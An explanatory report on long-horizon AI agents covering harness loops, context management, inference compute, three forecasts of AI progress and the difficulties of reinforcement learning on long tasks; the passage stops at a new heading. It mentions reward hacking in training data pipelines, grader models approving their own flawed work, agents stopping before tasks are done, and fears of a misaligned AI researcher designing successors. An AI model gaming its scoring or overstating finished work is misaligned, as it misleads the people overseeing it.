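# Long-Horizon AI Agents: Their Technical Trajectory and What It Means for Policy

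## What a long-horizon agent is and how it runs

A long-horizon AI agent is a language model that carries out a long task by acting, reading the result and acting again until the task ends. A task counts as long-horizon when it has many steps that depend on one another and would take a skilled person hours, days or more. Examples include moving a company's software to a new programming language and researching a firm before a takeover. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Tools include a web search, a command line, or a mouse and keyboard. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, runs the loop.

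### The model

A language model receives a text and predicts how it continues. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words (75,000 English words make about 100,000 tokens). It produces one token at a time, adding each to the text before predicting the next. Today's leading models are transformers, a type of neural network in which every token can draw information from the others through a calculation called attention. Attention weighs pairs of tokens, and a text of *n* tokens has about *n*² pairs, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

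The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. The model holds the details of its current job only there, because a run does not normally change the model itself. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the reference page for a model released in June 2026, lists a window of one million tokens. Epoch AI, a research group, equates that to ten copies of the first Harry Potter novel, or to only about half an hour of screen recording at two images a second. Accuracy can fall well before the window is full. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that all models recalled details less reliably as the text grew, though some declined more gradually than others. The loss has since shrunk, at least for looking things up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 96.3% on a test of finding particular passages in texts of half a million to a million tokens,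 compared with 73.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers build such a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge fixed collection of text, much of it from the web. This gives it knowledge and fluent language, but the pretrained model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. *Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026) gives the example of Galactica, a pretrained-only model that Meta made public in 2022, which would write a report on the benefits of eating crushed glass if a user asked for one.

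Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a scoring method marks the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separate an older form, where an attempt is a single answer to a single prompt, from the form that produces agents. There an attempt, or rollout, is a series of actions, each of which can change what the model sees next, and training maximises

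$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_{T-1}\right]$$

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers θ so that rollouts collect as much reward as possible, on average (the 𝔼), over their *T* steps. Each *r* is the reward for the action at one step, counting from step 0, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The older form is roughly the case *T* = 1. In many tasks the reward is zero at every step except the last, which is a large part of why long tasks are hard to train on.

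### One run, step by step

Suppose customers whose passwords contain an accented letter cannot log in to a website, and a programmer asks an agent to fix the bug. The table follows the loop that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| Step | What the model outputs | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Nothing yet | Joins the programmer's request to its standing instructions, a list of tools and a note on which folders the agent may change; sends all of it to the model |
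| Plan | A short list: reproduce the fault, find the cause, fix it, test | Stores the list and shows it to the programmer |
| Tool call | A request to search the login code and open a file | Checks permissions and runs the command |
| Result | Nothing | Adds the file's text to the history and sends the history back to the model |
| Test | An edit to the file, then a request to run the tests | Makes the edit, runs the tests, returns the report: two failures |
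| Revision | A second edit that responds to the failures, and a new request for tests | Makes the edit, runs the tests, returns the report: all pass |
| Stop | A message to the programmer, with no tool request in it | Ends the loop and hands back control |

The model only produces text, some of which the harness runs as commands on the computer. The harness does not help diagnose the bug. Kundel (2026), in *Codex, Behind the Harness*, lists the harness's jobs as assembling the context, exposing tools, managing execution and carrying state from one interaction to the next.

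Carrying state matters because Codex resends the full history with every request. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the last one, so the servers can reuse their earlier calculations, and the work of running the model grows in proportion to the length of the history rather than to its square. The end of the run also depends on the model. In Bolin's account, the loop finishes when the model sends a message instead of another tool request, whether or not the job is complete. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide from November 2026, still has a section for developers who find that "a turn ends before the work is done".

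### When a run outgrows the window

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it stops, and the results accumulate in its context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness has the model summarise the history as the window fills, then continues from the summary. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps design decisions, unsolved bugs and implementation details, and drops redundant tool output. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. A lighter version, which Anthropic calls tool-result clearing, deletes old results that the agent could fetch again and leaves a record that each call took place.

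During compaction, nobody knows which details will matter later, so a summary may record that a fix failed but omit why. An agent can partly avoid this problem by writing notes on its progress to files outside the window and reading them back when it needs them. In one of Anthropic's demonstrations, Claude played a Pokémon game for thousands of steps with the help of running tallies and maps kept in such notes. Using notes well seems to be partly a skill of the model. When Anthropic gave its models persistent files while they played the card game Slay the Spire, Fable 5's performance improved three times as much as that of the older Opus 4.8. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a system in Codex that lets the agent keep notes from window to window and also search earlier windows for a requirement or test result that the notes left out.

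Delegation is another way to save space. A lead agent keeps the plan and assigns parts of the work to sub-agents, each of which starts with an empty context window. A sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens searching and reading, but it typically returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

These arrangements change quickly because many of them exist to cover a weakness in a particular model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared its own estimate of its context window's limit, so engineers at Anthropic had the harness clear the window and start a fresh agent from a written handover. The next model they used, Opus 4.5, largely did not have this problem, and they removed the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes that harnesses in general encode assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated. By July 2026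 the company had cut over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newest models with no measurable loss on its coding tests, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

### Ways to spend inference compute

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. The same model can often do better on a task with more inference compute, which can be used in several ways.

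**Longer reasoning.** The model writes out more intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. Developers now offer the amount of reasoning as a setting. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) had OpenAI's newest model draw a pelican on a bicycle at three effort levels, and the drawings cost 11.55, 17.70 and 88.71 cents. The most expensive drawing had the most detail and cost nearly eight times as much as the cheapest.

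The loop can run for **more steps**, in which the agent reads more files, runs more tests and revises its work more times. But time spent is a poor guide to quality when comparing different models. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

**Parallel attempts with selection.** Several copies of a model try the same task, and the harness keeps the best result. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, where the model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. It solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If it had had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every try, it would have solved about 96% within four, so its failures clustered on the same tasks. Repetition helps little when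 a task is beyond a model's ability. The four-attempt scores also count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, whereas a user with four different answers still has to find the right one.

**Teams of agents.** Sub-agents can put more work into a task as well as save context space. In 2025, Anthropic found that a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents beat a lone Opus 4 by 90.2% on its internal research test. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the list, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed. Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to the team using enough tokens. According to Constellation Research, the company estimates that agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and teams about fifteen times as many.

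Teams of agents can also divide work by role. An engineer at Anthropic requested a program for making simple video games, once from a single agent and once from a team of three: a planner that expanded the request into 16 features, a generator that wrote the code, and an evaluator that clicked through the running program and reported faults. The team cost over 20 times as much. Its game was playable but unpolished, while the characters in the single agent's game did not respond to the controls. This was one request, judged by the person who built the system, so it is weak evidence of how large the advantage is. With the next model, Opus 4.6, the engineer found the evaluator unnecessary for tasks the generator could do reliably, but still useful for harder ones.

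### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Selection among attempts, the evaluator's reports and the rewards in reinforcement learning all need some way to tell good work from bad. A checkable task is one whose result a program can mark cheaply and reliably, such as code with a set of tests. An open-ended task needs judgement, or a long wait, before anyone can say how well it went. Four pieces of office work, from the cheapest to check to the dearest, give an idea of the range:

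1. Copying customer records into a new database. A program can compare the two sets in seconds.
2. Marking up a folder of supplier contracts to match the company's standard terms. Software can confirm that the required clauses are there, but a lawyer has to read the changes to see whether they are right.
3. Writing a due diligence memo on a firm that the board may buy. A reviewer must retrace the sources and also notice what is missing, which can take nearly as long as writing the memo.
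4. Recommending whether to enter a new market. Experts may disagree on the day, the outcome takes years, and it never reveals how the other choice would have turned out.

People already give agents tasks from the middle of this list. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes contract mark-up, due diligence for board presentations and research memos as typical uses.

Developers try to make tasks easier to check by writing a list of criteria, called a rubric, and having a second model score the work against it. The score's reliability depends on both the rubric and the model applying it. The same Anthropic engineer used this method for website design, with criteria for coherence, originality, craft and usability. Scores rose over 5 to 15 rounds and then levelled off, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. Telling the agents that the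 best designs are "museum quality" pushed the results towards one look. Agents also gave their own mediocre work high marks. When the engineer used a separate evaluator on software, its early versions found real faults but approved the work anyway, and its grading became reasonable only after several rounds of correction.

A task that is easy to check can still be hard to do. In KellyBench, a test from Taylor and Taylor's company General Reasoning, agents build statistical models and bet on a season of English Premier League football in a simulation based on past matches. A program can score the result instantly by reading the final balance. In the results they presented, every leading model lost money on average.

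### From o1 to the agents of late 2026

People expected AI systems that act to displace systems that only answer before there were models that made this practical. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that predates those models, argued that a person who approves every step becomes the bottleneck, because if that person accounts for half the time a process takes, improving the AI can at most double the speed of the process. The essay also argued that a system able to choose its own actions would be more intelligent, since it could decide what data to gather and how long to compute.

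No model could yet keep a long piece of work on course. Taylor and Taylor describe unpublished experiments at Meta that applied reinforcement learning to the intermediate reasoning of Llama models. The models scored higher on mathematics but did not learn to reconsider and backtrack. Ross Taylor now attributes this to weaker pretrained models, less computing power for reinforcement learning and short context windows (about 4,000 tokens for Llama 2), though no experiment separated their effects.

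OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model, meaning a model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, along with an account of its training. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, combined long reasoning with tool use, and Zhang and colleagues link models of this kind to researchers' shift from improving single answers to training agents. OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex the same month. According to 9to5Mac, by the spring of 2026 OpenAI had GPT-5.4, a model with a million-token context window and built-in computer use, as well as a desktop app for running several coding agents at once.

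Runs then stretched to days. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the payments company Stripe reported using it to make a change across a 50-million-line codebase in one day, a job that would have taken a team over two months by hand. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safety restrictions, worked largely autonomously on a genomics project for over a week. It assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species and trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science*, despite being a hundredth of the size.

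The leading public models at the start of December 2026 include Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November. They write and overhaul large programs, operate desktop software, and produce research memos, spreadsheets and presentations from a short instruction. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing the model settled two open questions in black-hole physics, formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and designed three electronic devices that worked. The models are less capable at routine professional work than these results might suggest. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional workflows, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% in September. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) puts its successor 5.2 points higher, at 64.5%, for less than a third of the cost.

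## Three forecasts of where agents are heading

People who agree on what agents can do today still disagree about the next few years. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, expects agents to spread through office work roughly in order of how easy the results are to check. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focus first on AI companies, where agents speed up the research that produces better agents. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect capability to grow fast, but think people and organisations will set the pace of change.

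### Agents spread in order of checkability

Ball (2025), in *Where We Are Headed*, asked readers to forget chatbots and picture software that plans, uses and builds tools, searches the internet, and writes to people and other agents. He wrote that these activities take up a very large part of the average knowledge worker's day, though they do not add up to a whole job.

Ball's argument starts with reinforcement learning. If a model already succeeds at a task some of the time, developers can train it on that task until it succeeds much more often. A model that always fails has no successes for training to reinforce. He drew this lesson from OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's report on R1, and he thought it applied beyond mathematics and code. OpenAI had also used the method to make Deep Research, an early agent that searches the web and writes reports, better at choosing what to do next.

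The order in which agents master different fields then depends on how easily their work can be checked. A program can mark a mathematics problem with very little compute, so a developer can run a huge number of training attempts. No program can mark a legal brief that way, but a second model can assess it fairly well, and these graders improve as the models do. Ball therefore expected real progress in law, though slower than in mathematics. Much of the forecast depends on good model graders. Without them, agents would master code and mathematics and then stall. Anthropic's early evaluators found real faults in software and approved it anyway, which suggests that good graders take work to build.

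Ball then considered how easily everyday office tasks can be checked. It is easy to verify that someone clicked the right button. Whether they found the right information is more subjective, but manageable in a narrow setting. Memos are trickier and need automated grading, and forms range from trivial to extremely hard. He suspected that if people occasionally asked themselves whether someone could easily check their current task, the answer would often be yes. Falling prices would also favor using agents. Ball compared an agent to a bright junior employee who charges $10,000 a month this year, $1,000 next year and $100 the year after.

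Laboratory science comes late in this order. An AI system may propose a theory quickly, but testing it takes money, time and laboratory space. The results often contradict the theory, which means more experiments, and even a confirmed discovery takes a long time to reach production. Ball expected spectacular results, such as cancer cures and room-temperature superconductors, in the mid to late 2030s, or perhaps sooner. Research done entirely on computers avoids most of these delays. The most important example is AI research, which he thought could begin to be automated by the end of 2025.

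For most people, the change over the next five to ten years would come through ordinary business software. While Ball was making notes for the essay, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI published a piece with what he called a "somewhat similar thesis". Firms would run teams of thousands of sales or coding agents and resize them at will. A chief executive's order would reach every agent intact, whereas today each layer of management may misread or quietly ignore it. Some established firms would fail to make the change, and competitors might be unable to replace those protected by regulation.

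Ball doubted that whole jobs would disappear within a few years, because an agent that is right 99% of the time still needs someone for the other 1%. Waymo's driverless taxis, for example, appeared to be about ten times safer than human drivers, but the company still employed remote staff to rescue stuck cars. He worried more about young people, because firms might hire only exceptional juniors except where the work is physical or the law requires a human. A recession would worsen this, since firms that cut staff might never refill the posts.

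By February 2026 Ball was treating the automation of AI research as a fact. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, is about AI systems that build better versions of themselves. In it he predicts that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading AI lab will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them agents.

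How much agents will contribute is less clear. Ball imagined a lab with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for small efficiency gains and 200 explore new approaches. He used an estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human researchers achieve gains of about 400% a year, meaning that the same computing power yields a model four times better. If gains grew in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers would bring gains of 4,000%. Ball thought this unlikely. People may already have found most of the gains worth having, in which case automation might raise the figure to 800%, or only to 480%. Agents also rarely came up with interesting research ideas, and deciding which projects get scarce computing power would still involve argument and office politics.

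*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published a week later, gave a range of outcomes. In the cautious case, noticeably better models arrive every one or two months. In the extreme case, superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) arrives within a few months to a couple of years after research automation starts in earnest. Ball thought an outcome between the two was most likely.

*Where We Are Headed Part II* recommends limiting developers' liability for what their customers do with AI, paired with voluntary certification by competing private bodies under government oversight. In 2026 Ball added that independent experts should verify whether AI labs follow their own safety policies.

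### Agents speed up AI research, and the gains compound

In Ball's order, AI research is one of many fields that agents reach, and an early one. Cotra and the AI Futures Project think it matters far more than the others, because agents increasingly help do the research that improves them. Agents help researchers find better training methods, which produce better agents, which help more. If this loop runs fast enough, the order in which agents reach law and accounting hardly matters, because the resulting systems could soon do both.

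The loop is held back because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, however many agents they have, and because each improvement takes more work to find than the last. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) accepts both points and concludes that agents must add more and more labour just to sustain a faster pace, which she thinks they are doing. Her main evidence is a METR study of Anthropic, which found that capabilities there advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. She roughly estimates that this pace would require researchers to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. If the acceleration compounds, what she calls the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, by about November 2027.

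Cotra had recently erred in the other direction. In January 2026, the best model succeeded half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about five hours, and she predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's figure at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged her forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was uncertain, with an error range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

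The AI Futures Project has worked out this forecast in the most detail. Its scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of the scenario, *Introducing AI 2027*, agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, AI passes the human level around the middle of the year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues later stressed that 2027 was only their single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they gave the event an even chance, were somewhat later.

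For a while, progress was slower than the scenario predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the progression from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. That month, a member of the group commenting on Ball's second essay on self-improvement estimated that the overall speed-up from AI was less than 50% and that full automation of AI research was probably some years away.

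The forecast dates then began to move earlier. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has reached that milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In July the group raised its estimate of the pace of progress from 65% to about 75% of the scenario's pace. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

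Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's study of Anthropic. They calculate that AI has raised the pace of progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026.

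All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave such a researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be able to automate all white-collar work. They base the 2027 date on several calculations.

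| What the calculation extends into the future | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in models' "research taste", their skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra research speed-up from each point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| The speed-up that researchers report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
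| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because most of these calculations draw on evidence from Anthropic. A mistake in METR's study or in Anthropic's own figures would shift several dates at once. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and say it may contain modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

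In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. The group believes making the risks very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China.

### Open-ended work and institutions set the pace

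Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November 2026, the day of the AI Futures Project's update. They call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect society to change much more slowly, at the speed of people and organisations.

The idea goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Narayanan and Kapoor published through the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, twelve days after *AI 2027*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They objected to treating AI as something like a separate species, a habit common among both optimists and pessimists. A normal technology has its effects as people find uses for it and reorganise their work around it. Where safety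 matters, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag behind innovation by decades.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks whose success is easy to verify. They accept that agents have improved rapidly on such tasks but see a "growing chasm" between those results and performance on open-ended work. A researcher has to find a question worth asking and recognise when an approach is going nowhere, and no test suite can grade either skill. In the group's first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. The group plans to repeat the trials regularly with better models and harnesses, and its view could change with the results. If Ball is right about model graders, agents should make real progress on open-ended work too, even if more slowly. If reviewers keep rejecting the agents' papers year after year,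 that would count against both Ball and the AI Futures Project.

The rest of the case applies even if agents become excellent at open-ended work. Suppose finding a drug takes three years of a twelve-year programme and clinical trials take most of the remainder. An AI system that found the drug overnight would shorten the programme by only a quarter. Kapoor and colleagues, who use medicine as their main example, disagree both with enthusiasts, who ignore the trials when they expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases rapidly, and with sceptics, who consider the matter closed because of the trials. They would instead ask what prevents testing drugs partly by computer simulation, and how regulators would have to change to allow it.

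Kapoor and colleagues place these attitudes on a chart with two axes, which show how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many AI chief executives rate the potential highly and neglect the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues argue that some of the industry's strongest critics do the same, and concentrate on slowing AI down because they too assume that a sufficiently capable system will overcome every obstacle. Other people see the obstacles clearly but want to preserve existing professions and rules. Kapoor and colleagues count resistance to self-driving cars as an example, given that the cars are safer than human drivers. They place themselves among the people who take both the potential and the obstacles seriously, a group they consider small.

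This forecast has fewer dates than *AI 2027*, which makes it harder to test, but Narayanan has named something that could overturn it. In his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, summarised in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he argued that the normal-technology framework is correct unless some discontinuity intervenes, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He also argued that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, although he expects the jobs of the future to be radically different. His view is therefore compatible with startling news from the AI labs, but not with mass replacement of office workers within months of such news.

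Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences centred on society's resilience. They see alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as only one part of that set. They also want serious reforms to the institutions that organise knowledge, work and government.

### What they agree on, and what divides them

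Proponents of all three forecasts expect AI capabilities to keep rising quickly. They agree that agents have made rapid progress on coding and other work that a program can check, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. In a September 2025 interview with Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ball said that superintelligence might come soon, though he considered most proposals for governing it premature. Kapoor and colleagues want to measure progress towards self-improving AI to give society early warning.

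More than one of the forecasts could come true. Agents might multiply the pace of AI research while hospitals and courts take decades to change. Meanwhile, agents might take on office work in the order Ball predicts, according to how easily it can be checked. The dispute is mostly about how strong each effect is and which comes first, which depends on the answers to seven questions.

1. Can reinforcement learning extend to much longer tasks? Ball's argument needs a model that sometimes succeeds. On a job of several weeks each attempt is expensive and success may be rare, so there is less to learn from. In February 2026 he still saw problems with reliability when agents ran experiments over several days.

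2. What do measured task lengths mean? Cotra considers METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, the most useful way to make test scores intuitive. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They now also use AI companies' revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up their programmers.

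3. Does skill reach open-ended work? Ball relies on model graders to get it there, while Kapoor and colleagues see a gap that is widening. The AI Futures Project needs less than either: its loop can start once agents have good judgement about AI research, even if they remain poor at writing legal briefs.

4. What do long runs cost? Ball's tenfold yearly fall in price applies to a fixed level of performance. Users who always want the best available work may see their bills rise, since the newest agents can run for days and in teams. An agent that costs as much as the employee it assists will spread slowly, however capable it is.

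5. Do gains in AI research compound? The most dramatic dates depend on this. If improvements get harder to find faster than agents add labour, or if experiments have to queue for chips, the outcome may look more like Ball's cautious case, with better models every month or two and no explosion.

6. How fast do different sectors adopt agents? Ball expects existing firms to need time, and Kapoor and colleagues expect organisational change to set the pace for society as a whole. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of automated white-collar work before 2028 does not contradict them directly, because it concerns what AI will be able to do and leaves open how soon employers will use it.

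7. Can people supervise long runs? Ball imagines humans stepping in when something goes wrong, like Waymo's remote staff, which works only if somebody notices. A taxi that stops in the road is easy to notice, but a wrong assumption on the second day of a week-long run may not be. The AI Futures Project thinks that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and fears that a misaligned one would go on to design its own successors.

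## Can reinforcement learning be extended to tasks of days and weeks?

Ball's forecast depends on models already succeeding some of the time, which is less likely on long tasks. Even when a model succeeds, its only feedback on thousands of separate decisions is one score at the end.

The days and weeks here refer to how long a task would take a skilled person. Agents are often much faster, as in Fable 5's one-day change to Stripe's code. Some developers already train on attempts that last six hours, which can cover several days of human work. Training on attempts that take the agent itself a week is much harder.

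### One training step

In the earlier example, a website rejects passwords with accented letters. The computer's state at any moment includes its files, its running programs and the latest test results. The model's input includes only the part of that state in its context window. Each action, such as a request to open a file, moves the computer to a new state. A rollout is the whole sequence of states and actions, $s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \dots$, up to the end of the task. The reward is 1 if the login tests pass at the end and 0 if they fail.

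A reward of 1 means little by itself, because on an easy task nearly every rollout earns it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced and many developers have since modified, compares several rollouts of the same task. The model attempts the task *G* times, and GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

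If 2 of 8 rollouts fix the bug, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the two successes more likely and the tokens in the six failures less likely. The rarer outcome always has the advantage with the larger magnitude, so if 7 of the 8 had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of only +0.38, and the one failure −2.65.

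When all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, start from an objective that is close to this one:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\text{mean}_i\,\text{mean}_t\,L_{i,t}\right],\qquad L_{i,t}=\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\right)$$

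Here $L_{i,t}$ is the contribution of token *t* in rollout *i*. The objective averages it over the tokens of each rollout, and then over the *G* rollouts. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token *t* under the updated model divided by its probability when it was generated. The clip function keeps this ratio near 1. With ε = 0.2, once a token in a successful rollout has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further adds nothing to the objective. This limits how much a few lucky rollouts can change the model in one step.

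Every token the model generates in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it belonged to the crucial discovery or to a pointless search. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, notes that training ignores text returned by the environment.

### Why longer tasks teach less

Success quickly becomes rare as tasks get longer. *HiMAC* (2026) points out that the chance of producing an ideal sequence of actions falls exponentially with the sequence's length. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Real agents do better because they notice and fix some of their mistakes.

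At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a group of eight rollouts contains no success 0.999⁸ = 99.2% of the time, so nearly all the computing power goes to groups that provide no learning signal. At the same success rate, a group of 512 has a 40% chance of containing at least one success. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that large groups were essential for discovering rare successes on hard problems, although groups larger than 512 brought no further benefit. Each rollout in that study was a single answer to a mathematics problem. For a task that takes an agent six hours, 512 rollouts would take 128 days of total running time.

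A pass/fail reward also provides very little information. The maximum is one bit per rollout, reached only when success and failure are equally likely. If the agent succeeds once in 1,000 rollouts, the reward provides an average of about 0.01 bits per rollout, whether each rollout has ten steps or ten thousand.

Training has to spread that information over every action in the rollout. If the agent correctly diagnoses the login bug, then breaks something unrelated 800 steps later, the failure counts against the diagnosis as much as against the mistake. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) measured this credit assignment problem with a small model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. After GRPO training, the model succeeded on 76.7% of tasks that needed at most four steps but only 53.5% of those that needed more than seven. Between 39% and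 47% of the training rollouts completed part of the task but scored zero, the same as complete failures. The same action in the same situation could be rewarded in one rollout and penalized in another, and less than 20% of the learning signal remained after these opposing signals cancelled out.

Final scores are also noisier on long tasks. The same action can receive different scores depending on what happens afterwards, and *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that the variance of these scores can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

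Long tasks are usually harder than short ones in other ways too, so it is difficult to attribute training problems to length itself. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares tasks that have identical decision rules and differ only in how many actions they require. Increasing the number of actions alone made training severely unstable.

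Long rollouts also create a timing problem. The American company Reflection trained its open-weight model Beam for four weeks on 10,500 chips. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the median rollout took about 12 minutes and roughly 2% took more than an hour. In about one in five training steps, at least one rollout had run for over six hours. The other chips can either sit idle until that rollout finishes or carry on, in which case its data come from an outdated version of the model.

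### Where the tasks come from

Each training task needs a working computer environment and a way to score the result. Reflection gathered several million tasks from open-source collections, commercial vendors and its own generators, and kept nearly one million. It rejected tasks that Beam nearly always solved or nearly always failed, because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. The right difficulty depends on the model's ability, so a developer has to keep finding harder tasks as the model improves.

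For software tasks, Reflection's agents took a past change to a real program, rebuilt the program as it stood before the change, and wrote a test, called a verifier, that had to fail on the old version and pass on the new one. Other agents then looked for requirements that the verifier enforced but the instructions left out, and tried to write incomplete solutions that would still pass. During training, another model checked passing solutions for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method.

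Longer tasks need to come from other sources. Reflection's agents also removed a substantial feature and its tests from a working program, then had the model rebuild the feature. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) had their agent reproduce published machine-learning papers and barred it from using the original code.

Both methods start from work that people have already finished. This suits software and published research, which exist in large quantities and can be rerun on a computer. It is less suited to business decisions such as entering a new market, because few companies could supply a thousand past examples and nobody can rerun them.

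### Starting with shorter tasks

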